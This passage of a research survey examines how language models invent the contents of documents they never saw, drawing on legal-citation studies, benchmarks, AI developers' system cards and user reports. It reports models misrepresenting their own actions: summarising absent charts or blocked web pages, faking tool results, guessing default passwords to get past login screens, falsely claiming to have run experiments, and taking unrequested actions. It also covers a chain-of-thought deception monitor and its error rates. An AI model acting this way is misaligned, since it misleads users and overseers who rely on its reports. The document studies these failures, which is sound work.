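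The April chart is captioned "Dishonesty rate" and gives Mythos Preview the highest figure, 80.0%, but the text beside it describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model. The caption is almost certainly a mistake, and the bars show honesty rates. If the chart uses the same measure as the May card, Mythos Preview went along with at most 20% of the indirect questions.

In May, Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made the questions much harder by then, because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on an earlier version. The rates therefore apply to difficult cases, and comparing them with PhantomBench is not very useful. Anthropic also wrote the questions, ran the test and trained the models.

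A smaller test in the May card more closely resembles asking what a manual contains. Anthropic asked its models for the exact command to run a software tool that was not in their training data, and the models could not look it up. The right response was to admit not knowing. Opus 4.8 achieved a near-perfect score, a more than tenfold improvement on its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. An exact command, like the property limit in a flood manual, cannot be inferred from general patterns. The result suggests that a recent model can learn to abstain when asked for such details. It does not show that the same model would decline to outline the tool's main features, a looser kind of question on which models did worse in PhantomBench.

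Results for the newest Claude models are harder to find. Anthropic included a false-premise test in its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the honesty section of its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no such test. *Anthropic's Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026) also lists none in its summary of the honesty tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released in September.

### Length, format, number and insistence

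A question about "the five stages" of a manual assumes both that the manual exists and that it has five stages. PhantomBench does not measure the effect of including the number. One of its prompts asks for "the three most similar entities" to an invented term, but Jung and Gonen do not compare it with prompts that ask for a different number or none. They also do not vary the length or layout of the answer. Anthropic's false-premise test changes only whether the question is direct. Parekh and colleagues asked Gemini for a table, and it filled the table with phrases that were in none of the papers, but they did not repeat the request without a table for comparison.

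A suitable experiment would keep one invented title, change one feature of the request at a time, and count the invented claims in each reply. Asking for five stages might make a model answer when it would otherwise have abstained, or it might only add inventions to replies that would have contained some anyway. A hallucination rate that counts each reply once would detect only the first effect.

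There is more evidence on insistence, though all of it is indirect:

- GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess. But the questions had true answers, and the encouragement came at the start instead of after an abstention.
- In another part of the May card, Anthropic gave models science and mathematics problems along with a wrong answer from the user, who in some versions also pressed the model to accept it. Opus 4.8 reached the right answer more often than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, but less often than Mythos Preview. A model can work through a mathematics problem and find the user's mistake, whereas no amount of reasoning will recover the contents of a missing manual.
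- A public test called MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) puts pressure on it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave way more often than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for claims such as that aliens built the pyramids, partly because it judged them to be low in harm. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 held to its beliefs more often than Claude Opus 5.5 but less often than the older Sonnet 5.

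The reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 could extend to documents, since a list of stages for a flood manual looks more harmless than a conspiracy theory. But MASK concerns claims that the model treats as false. A model with no information about a manual has no belief about its stages, so it can contradict only the fact that it does not know them. None of these tests reproduces the kind of pressure a user applies by replying "Just give me the main points" to an honest "I have no information about that manual."

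## Tests with real but little-known documents

Checking a reply about a real document is slow because someone has to compare it with the document's contents. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. Replies can also be partly right by luck. For example, a generic list of stages for a flood manual might match some of the stages in the real one.

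Most researchers avoid the second problem by asking for details that a model cannot guess from a general idea of the subject, such as an author's name. This makes the grading more reliable, but the results apply less well to predictable contents such as chapter headings.

### Questions about named court cases

The closest large study of questions about named documents used court decisions. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They tested four 2023 models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They gave the models the name of a case, usually with its citation (the volume and page where the decision appears), but not its text.

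The easiest of the fourteen tasks required information from the top of a decision, such as the court or the author. Harder ones required something from the text, such as a quotation or a case that the decision cites. The hardest included identifying the procedural posture (how the case reached the court) and the central holding (the legal principle the decision stands for).

For nine tasks, existing databases supplied the right answers. For the other five, the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the replies, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer escapes detection, so these rates are minimums. GPT-4's hallucination rates, in percent and without examples in the prompt, included:

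| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 20.4 | 23.7 | 17.4 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 49.0 | 82.9 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 39.9 | 49.4 | not asked |
| Name a case that it cites | 92.2 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Factual background | at least 46 | at least 75 | at least 71 |
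| Procedural posture | at least 47 | at least 66 | at least 73 |
| Later history | at least 8 | at least 45 | at least 48 |
| Central holding | at least 60 | at least 83 | at least 77 |

With three worked examples in the prompt, the overall rates on the database-checked tasks ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

The table is an imperfect ranking of the tasks, because some answers are easier to guess than others. Random guessing would get half the affirm-or-reverse questions right, so GPT-4's result of 49.4% suggests that it had almost no usable information about those appeals. The court is easier to guess in Supreme Court cases, because the citation in the question reveals the level of the court, and there is only one Supreme Court, compared with 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts.

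Another reason the 8% for later history is misleading is that GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision. This is wrong for many cases, but GPT-4 was consistent, so the contradiction check found few contradictions. A model that gave the same generic list of chapters for the flood manual every time would also pass.

The prompt can greatly affect whether a model invents a quotation or abstains. When asked for a word-for-word quotation without being shown examples, GPT-4 abstained on 99.9% of the lower-court cases. With three examples of correct quotations, it invented a quotation for 64% of the appeals cases and 74% of the district cases, and abstained on the rest. Almost no quotation passed the check at any court level. The sample probably includes some much-quoted Supreme Court opinions, so the check may have been too strict. Examples did not always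 reduce abstention. When asked for a district case's citation, GPT-4 abstained 73% of the time with examples and 39% without.

Even among Supreme Court cases, the models hallucinated more about the obscure ones. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions. For every model except Llama 2, hallucinations fell sharply only above about the 90th percentile. Errors were also more common for the oldest and newest cases than for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Prominence does not explain all the differences in accuracy, though, since among the courts of appeals the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

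When the models got an author wrong, they overused a few names. Llama 2 often named Justice Story, and PaLM 2 often named Justice McLean. Both were real, important judges, so a reader would have little reason to doubt the answer.

### A real case with an invented part

Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises about real cases. In one, they asked what a named judge, who had not dissented, had argued in dissent. GPT-4 described the non-existent dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. In another, they asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it had never overruled. GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 100%.

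Llama 2 almost never accepted these premises, but it often rejected them by replying that the real case or judge did not exist. The scoring counted these replies as successes.

GPT-4 did much better on cases that were entirely invented. When asked whether each case existed, yes or no, it accepted between 0% and 7% of them as real, depending on the court. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to a preference for denying that cases exist, but GPT-4 also accepted about 80% of the real cases, so it was distinguishing real from invented cases fairly well. Yet it could reject an invented case and still describe an invented dissent in a real one. The two tests used different question formats, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, a user who asks about the "five stages" of a real manual that has none may be at more risk than one who gets the title wrong.

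All four models are now obsolete, and none of the later studies described here repeats the full set of questions on newer ones. Two legal tests come fairly close:

- *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examined the laws and court precedents that models, including GPT-4o and o3, cited in written exam answers. An annotator classified 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws. The models chose what to cite, so this is a test of inventing references more than of describing a document.
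- *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. On 142 questions from an outside legal expert, those with false premises frequently produced some of the highest hallucination rates. GPT-5 and GPT-4 had similar rates overall, though GPT-5 made fewer severe errors.

### How often a subject appears in the training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of rarity more directly in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The more of these documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly.

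*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata with a popularity score for each subject. According to the summary in *CoLoTa* (2025), models were less able to memorise facts about little-known subjects. The same summary describes the link Kandpal and colleagues found as both correlational and causal.

Larger models learned rare facts better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe failures on rare knowledge as persistent, even though scaling has improved average performance.

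### Naming the authors of a paper

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a document's rarity by giving three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asking who wrote them. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, and they could not search. The researchers used citation counts to estimate how often each paper appears in training data, after checking that highly cited papers appear more often in two large open text collections.

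They scored each list of authors as follows:

error rate = (invented names + missing names) / (correct names + invented names + missing names)

If a paper has three authors and the model gives three names, one of them right, then two names are invented and two are missing. Four of the five names are errors, so the error rate is 80%.

For papers with two or fewer citations, the average error rate was above 98% in all three models. For the most-cited papers, it was about 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, which would lower an error rate of 90% to about 85%. Papers with two or fewer citations made up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which the sample was drawn.

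The errors seem to reflect what is typical of papers in the same field. Answers about single-author papers listed an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them invented, presumably because most papers in these fields have several authors. Answers about papers with eleven or more authors listed only 10 names, 7 of them invented. The invented names also had roughly the same ethnic distribution as those of real authors. Chinese names, for example, made up 16.2% of the names in the dataset and 17.3% of the invented ones.

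In replies where GPT-4o named at least one author correctly, it still missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues then made the question multiple choice, offering the true list of authors and three other lists from the same field. GPT-4o's accuracy on the least-cited papers was 79% after a correction for guessing. They conclude that the model usually holds the information but fails to retrieve it. This may overstate what the model knows, because it could match names to a topic without recalling the paper, much as models in the "shared imagination" experiment agreed on answers about concepts that did not exist. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced an author with a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed far above chance.

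There is better evidence that models encode how well known a paper is. In two open models, the researchers could estimate a paper's citation count from the model's internal activations just before the reply began. This estimate accounted for about 60% of the variation, while an estimate based only on the title's wording accounted for 13%. When the researchers suppressed this signal, the tested models made more errors on papers whose authors they had previously named correctly. The signal may be related to the features for familiar and unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

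The prompt required a list of names and included no option to abstain. The 98% figure therefore shows how little the models could recall about obscure papers, but it does not measure how often an assistant would name false authors if it could decline.

### Scoring wrong answers against abstentions

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does give models that freedom. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models had no search, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The benchmark has three main measures:

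- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by everything that was not fully correct, which means wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It measures how often the model gets a question wrong when it could have abstained.
- The index, now called the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100.

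Here are two hypothetical models on 100 questions, with no partly correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 5/55 = 9% |
| Index | 30 | 40 |

Model A recalls more, but model B has the higher index because it makes far fewer errors. Model A is wrong on 30% of the questions. Its hallucination rate of 75% is not the percentage of its answers that are wrong.

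At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8.

Models have improved quickly since then. In April 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, from different models. In the November 2026 results of its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so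 the comparison probably understates the progress.

These results show that a current model can recall a great deal and still abstain on most of what it cannot recall. They apply less well to questions about documents, because Jackson and colleagues removed or rewrote questions that depended on a single source, including one about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed. They made an exception for fields such as law, where the details of a text matter. One example in the grading instructions concerns *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision about a 79-acre farm. The farm was in Faulkner County, and the sample wrong answer is Polk County, also in Arkansas.

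The prompt also favours abstention more than most prompts do. People who ask about a manual seldom add that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, and GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA showed that such instructions can make a large difference.

### Which parts of a document go wrong

A model can be wrong about a document's bibliographic details, its contents, or both. Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, research and medical guidelines and required a citation for each factual claim. An automated judge checked whether the cited work existed and whether it supported the claim. Across these subjects and a set of coding questions, Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it.

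Even when models could search and found a real source, they often made errors about its contents. One reply correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

Identifying a paper from its contents is also difficult. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models a description of the cause, effect and setting studied in an economics or finance paper, and asked them to name the paper. Closed models got the title, the journal and at least one author right for an average of 22.7% of 68 papers, and open models did so for 0.6%.

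Numerical results have had less attention. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model had memorised published findings before they asked it to reanalyse the data. They gave it the reference for a study and the claim being tested, then asked for the effect size. They treated any answer within 0.05 of the published figure, on a standard scale, as a possible sign of memorisation, although a lucky guess could also fall within that range. They found no evidence of direct memorisation.

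For court decisions, the central holding was among the details that models got right least often, and for papers, models named the later authors less reliably than the first. But these studies use different models and scoring rules, so they cannot show whether a model is more likely to invent a document's author, date or conclusions. None of them had models describe the structure of a named document, or describe named books, technical standards, government reports, manuals or toolkits. Fan and colleagues based some questions on clinical guidelines, but the questions seldom named the guideline.

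A test on manuals would have to separate recall from a good guess. One way would be to compare each reply with the manual in question and with several similar manuals. Only details that match that manual and not the others would be good evidence of recall.

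## Tests in which the document was never delivered

Anyone with the full context can check whether the Harbour Towns manual is in the conversation, so tests of undelivered documents need no answer key. If a user writes "Summarise the attached manual" and no file came with the message, any summary is a fabrication. It is much harder to establish from outside whether a model can recall anything about the manual.

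### What the model receives when a file goes missing

A language model does not open files itself. Software around it converts a file into text or image data and places the result in the context, next to the user's message. This can go wrong at several points:

| What went wrong | What the context may contain |
|---|---|
| The upload failed, or the user forgot to attach the file | A message that refers to an attachment, and nothing else |
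| The PDF is a scan, so it holds pictures of pages and no text to extract | The message, a file name and blank or garbled text |
| The website blocked the request | The message, the address and perhaps an error code or the text of a login page |
| The search or file-reading tool broke | The message and an error, or an empty result |
| The assistant has no such tool | The message alone |

Some assistants also pass on each page as an image, in which case the model may be able to read a scan.

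When a user forgets to attach a document, the model receives no error code. It can detect the omission only by comparing the phrase "the attached manual" with the absence of any manual, while the request itself makes a summary the likely continuation. A file name can make an invented summary more likely, because a name like "Flood-warden-manual-final.pdf" gives the document's type and subject, which are enough to generate a plausible set of chapters.

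### Questions about charts with the charts removed

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two tests of this kind. For one, OpenAI took CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and removed all the images. The other used browsing tasks in which the tools were broken. A further test gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access. OpenAI measured the share of responses that it classified as deceptive:

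| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding with an unremovable obstacle | 47% | 17% |

o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model until gpt-5-thinking replaced it in August 2025, and both are now out of date. The results table omits the number of questions and the margin of error, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

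The 87% is striking because o3 was a capable model and needed no specialist knowledge to reply that there was no chart. The form of the questions may partly explain this. A question about which curve peaks first presupposes a chart with several curves and narrows the answer to a short label. It also reads like an exam question, and a model trained on many such questions may have learned that they always have an answer.

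o3 did somewhat better with broken tools than with missing images, as one would expect if errors help a model to register a failure. The tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm this, though, and gpt-5-thinking did about equally well on both.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning. A model may learn to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader because it earns a high reward when this works. If a chart fails to load during training and the grader checks only the final answer, guessing earns more reward on average than not answering, just as it earns a higher score on benchmarks that mark answers only right or wrong.

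Anthropic found a comparable flaw in its own training. Some of Mythos 5.1's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt gave no valid username or password. According to Anthropic, this rewarded the model for guessing common ones, such as "admin" and "admin123". The company then tested released Claude models on other computer tasks that lacked credentials, and every model made some attempt to get past the login screen in every run. These included older models, so the faulty tasks in Mythos 5.1's training cannot be the whole explanation. Guessing a password is different from inventing a summary, but in both cases the model carries on without something it needs.

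For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI reversed the incentive. It created tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from settings in which earlier reasoning models had done badly:

- In coding tasks, the model lacked something essential, or the job was too large to finish.
- In tasks that required tools, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. Earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable.
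- In other requests, OpenAI removed important content, to imitate cases such as a question about an image that is not available.

Teaching a model to admit that an image is missing should be easier than teaching it to abstain on obscure facts. The model does not have to judge its own recall, only whether the context contains image data. It could in principle learn to decline only when the data is missing, without losing any accuracy on ordinary questions.

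The results fit this reasoning, but they don't isolate the effect of the training. OpenAI compared two models that differ in many ways, not gpt-5-thinking with a version trained without the impossible tasks. The tests also closely resemble the training, so they mainly show that the model learned what OpenAI trained it to do. On AbstentionBench, where questions can be unanswerable for many other reasons, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose only from 44% to 53%, so a model that has learned to report a missing chart may still describe the stages in a manual that does not exist.

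### From staged failures to real conversations

Staged tests show how a model behaves when something is missing, but not how often people run into the problem. To estimate that, OpenAI used a monitor to check models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before replying, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

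These figures cover every kind of deception that OpenAI measured, some of it minor, so the share involving missing files could be very small. The monitor's accuracy in real use is also uncertain. On an internal set of examples, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the examples. If only 1% of real responses are deceptive, a monitor that catches 84% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses will flag about 1.8% of all responses, and more than half of those flags will be wrong.

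The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) use past conversations instead of the tests with missing images and broken tools. OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each one. It then labelled the replies automatically for several types of deception. These now included requesting unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, both of which OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

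The new method is closer to everyday use but much less sensitive to rare failures. If one conversation in 200 referred to a file that never arrived, a model that invented the contents in 87% of those cases would do so in about 0.4% of all conversations, and a model that invented them in 9% would do so in about 0.05%. The first model would invent contents almost ten times as often when a file was missing, but the overall deception rates would differ by less than half a percentage point.

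Replaying an old conversation also may not faithfully reproduce a failed upload or a broken tool. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to reproduce all the contexts and environments in which people use its models, and such failures are part of those environments. OpenAI uses the results mainly to check that a new model is not much worse than the last, and it found no sign of a very large increase in misaligned behaviour.

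Another result in the same card gives some reason to keep testing directly. On HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. This made its answers more precise when the user had supplied enough information, and its overall score rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on the part of the benchmark where OpenAI noted the change. But OpenAI lists as one of the model's main weaknesses that it is worse at seeking context when information may be missing. The benchmark did not test attachments, but a developer who tries to reduce needless questions could also reduce necessary ones.

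### Anthropic's prompts with something missing

Anthropic has two sets of 500 prompts, one for missing content and one for missing tools. In the missing-reference set, a prompt might have an unfilled slot in a template, mention a missing attachment, or refer to an earlier conversation that never happened. The model should ask for the missing piece. In the unavailable-tool set, the user wants the model to run code, read a file, run a system command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do it. The model should say so, and may suggest something the user could run instead.

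Anthropic gave the April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview only as a chart, but Anthropic repeated them as numbers in June, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They agree with the 93.8% and 84.8% in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the unofficial summary. The table shows the share of replies without an invention:

| Model | Missing reference | Unavailable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
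| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |

Mythos 5 invented something for about 90 of the 500 prompts with a missing reference, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain the two-point gap between these models on unavailable tools, but not this 12-point gap. Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it should behave the same way except when its safeguards pass a request to another model.

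Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This gave it more correct answers on factual questions but also more inventions when the context was incomplete. The explanation is plausible, but the tendency cannot be uniform, because Mythos 5 did no worse than Mythos Preview when a tool was missing. It also had a perfect score on the test that asked for the exact command to run an unfamiliar software tool, so it could admit not knowing a precise detail and still invent the contents of something it was never given.

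The 82% is hard to interpret for documents because the test mixes several kinds of prompt. Filling in a name when a template reads "Write a thank-you letter to [name]" does little harm, but inventing the main recommendations of a report that was never attached could mislead someone badly. Anthropic does not give separate rates for attachments, template slots and imaginary conversations, so the 90 failures could include many cases of invented attachment contents or only a few.

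Anthropic chose the prompts because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate on them. This makes the test difficult, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. It also makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it otherwise would, and the test can miss prompts that only a newer model gets wrong.

Every prompt in both sets is missing something, so a model could do well by always declining, as with invented names. A fairer test would pair each prompt with a complete version and count both invented contents and needless refusals.

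Anthropic's researchers read the replies and found that earlier models often wrote out an imitation of a tool call and its result, as though a database or system command had run. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. With a document, a model would imitate opening the manual and then write several paragraphs of its supposed text. This could be worse than an ordinary invented summary, because the model then generates the rest of its answer from the imitation, much as it would from a real file.

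### A broader measure for newer models

The improvement that Anthropic reports in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes from an automated audit, and the card's honesty section does not include the two sets of prompts. In about 4,100 audit sessions, another AI model played the user, set up scenarios and simulated or supplied tools. A judge model then scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures. One of these, "input hallucination", covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages.

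Mythos 5.1 did significantly better on this measure than previous models. But the measure counts both inventing the contents of a file that never arrived and misreading a file that did, so a model could improve by reading real files more carefully while still inventing the contents of missing ones. The audit therefore does not show whether Mythos 5.1 has recovered the 12 points that Mythos 5 lost on missing references.

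The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. The judge scored almost every session on almost every measure, including sessions where a missing file was unlikely to come up. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. The judge, Mythos 5, had done worse on missing references than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although spotting an invented file in a transcript may be easier than not inventing one.

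Other evidence in the same card suggests Claude models have become more accurate about their own actions. The audit found fewer false claims of having completed a task. Anthropic also used a classifier during training to flag episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by all the models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Such a report resembles a claim to have read an unopened file, but the classifier covered far more than reading.

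### When the file arrives but the answer is not in it

A model can also receive a document that does not answer the question. In the RepLiQA experiment, models abstained more often on unanswerable questions when they had the document than when they did not, perhaps because they could compare the question with the text.

Partial delivery lies between these cases. Suppose a flood manual has four chapters of text and a scanned appendix, and the software extracts only the chapters. When asked about the appendix, the model would have what looked like a complete document that mentions one. It would have to infer that part of the file was missing, despite having plenty of real material from which to build an answer. Such an answer could be especially convincing, because the user would recognise much of it from the manual. OpenAI's chart test does not cover this case, because it removes every image,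 and Anthropic does not list partly extracted files among its examples.

### Deception, error or indifference to truth

OpenAI and Anthropic describe very similar behaviour in different terms. OpenAI calls it deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. Anthropic calls it a "situational hallucination", an error a model makes about its own circumstances, and treats it as a problem of self-awareness.

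The two labels are more compatible than they sound, because OpenAI's definition does not mention intent. If a model that has received no chart replies "The chart shows a steady rise", it implies that it examined one. That misrepresents its actions, whether or not the model registered that the chart was missing. The 87% for o3 therefore means that it usually gave a false impression, not that it usually set out to mislead.

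The other half of the definition is stricter, because a reply can misrepresent the model's reasoning only if the two differ. If the model writes in its chain of thought that there is no attachment and then summarises one in its reply, "deception" is much closer to its everyday meaning. OpenAI's monitor can detect such cases because it has access to the reasoning. OpenAI points out that models without readable reasoning may have the same problem, though it is much harder to study in them.

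The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater offer a third description in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a language model's purpose is to produce text that resembles human writing, so it neither tracks the truth in order to hide it, as a liar does, nor tries to get it right, as someone who makes an honest mistake does. They also object to the term "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has misperceived something.

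This account fits a model that has only learned to predict text, because a summary is a likely continuation of "Summarise the attached manual" whether or not a manual is attached. The account is less obviously right about gpt-5-thinking. Its developers rewarded it for admitting that something was missing, and it gave a false impression in only 9% of the chart tests, so its replies evidently depend to some extent on whether the image is there. A defender of the account could answer that the training changed which replies earn a reward without giving the model any concern for truth. Test results cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on what it would mean for a model to be concerned about anything.

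Tools that turn a model's internal activity into written descriptions can help show whether the model contains the information that something is missing when it invents it. Anthropic gives an example from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a coding session where it couldn't run code, the model wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game, then falsely claimed that the second had won decisively "in my runs". Anthropic's researchers used such a tool to examine that point in the reply. The descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session" and indicated that the model was making up an account of an experiment.

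The same investigation found another pattern that looks more like error. In some cases, the model took an important action the user had not requested, while its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. Both patterns come mostly from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the company does not say how common either is.

The browser-game example is not conclusive evidence of deception either. The written descriptions are also generated text and may be inaccurate. Even if they are accurate, a model can contain information that has too little influence on its reply, as Nguyen and colleagues found in open models. A person who claims to have run an experiment while knowing they did not is lying, but in a model, the part that represents the fact may be only loosely connected to the part that produces the claim.

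Researchers could study missing documents the same way, by giving a model the same request with and without the attachment and checking whether its internal activity distinguishes the two cases when it invents a summary. If it does not, the invention is a mistake about what the context contains. If it does, and strengthening that signal makes the model ask for the file, then the model had the information but other influences outweighed it. The model would clearly be deceptive in the ordinary sense only if it used that information to make its invention harder to detect.

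## Reports from everyday use

OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers knew in advance that something was missing from their prompts, but users usually don't. Most people who have published a clear case of invented contents recognised it only because they had written the document themselves.

### Summaries written from a web address

In March 2023 ChatGPT could not open web pages, but many users believed it could, because it summarised the links they pasted. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, tested this by making up four addresses on Ars Technica, a real technology news site. None of them led to a page, so ChatGPT had only the words and date in each address to go on:

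| Words in the address | Date in the address | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift is secretly a panda | March 2023 | Declined, because the article was fictional |
| Taylor Swift discovers new breed of panda | March 2023 | Declined, because the article was fictitious |
| Taylor Swift argues for science education | March 2023 | Declined, because the event was in the future |
| Taylor Swift argues for science education | March 2021 | Summarised the article |

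The summary described a tweet that Swift had supposedly written for a science teachers' conference and added background about her support for the 2017 March for Science. The last two addresses differ only in the year. ChatGPT seems to have rejected the first of them because March 2023 was later than its training data.

The refusals made the summaries more convincing because each refusal seemed to follow a failed attempt to open the page. Willison, an experienced user, briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had gained web access. When he pasted a link to a Google document, ChatGPT declined and asked for a "publicly accessible link", which it could not have opened either. The address of a Google document contains random characters instead of a title, which may be why ChatGPT did not attempt a summary.

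GPT-4, released that month, sometimes replied that it could not open pages. But when Willison gave it the 2021 address, it described an Ars Technica opinion piece, supposedly by Swift herself, about climate change, pandemics and AI. Both models described an article on the subject in the address, but they named different authors. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could read stored copies of pages, did better. It searched for the words in the address, replied that the article was not available and offered information from other sources.

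ChatGPT later gained the ability to browse, but websites could still block it. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes a case from May 2024. Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave GPT-4o the address of an article he had written and asked for a summary. The Verge's robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors may read, barred ChatGPT's browser from the whole site, but GPT-4o invented a summary anyway. Willison does not say whether the model received an error message. If it did, it wrote the summary despite direct evidence of the failure; otherwise, it was in much the same position as ChatGPT in 2023.

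### What happens when the user objects

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to mention in a letter to an agent. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) reproduces the conversation in unedited screenshots. ChatGPT quoted lines that she had not written and responded as though it had opened links that did not work. When she began to suspect that it was not reading the essays, she questioned it, and it eventually called itself "careless and dishonest".

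The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *LLMs* that the model probably never read the links. He also warns against taking the confession at face value, since the model was only producing words that suited the conversation. A model can produce the likely replies, praise when a writer asks about her essays and an apology when she catches a mistake, without reading the essays.

A second writer tried what appears to be the same experiment with GPT-4o and published the exchange as text in *When The Oracle Lies*. The essay was called "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank", and the conversation went through three stages:

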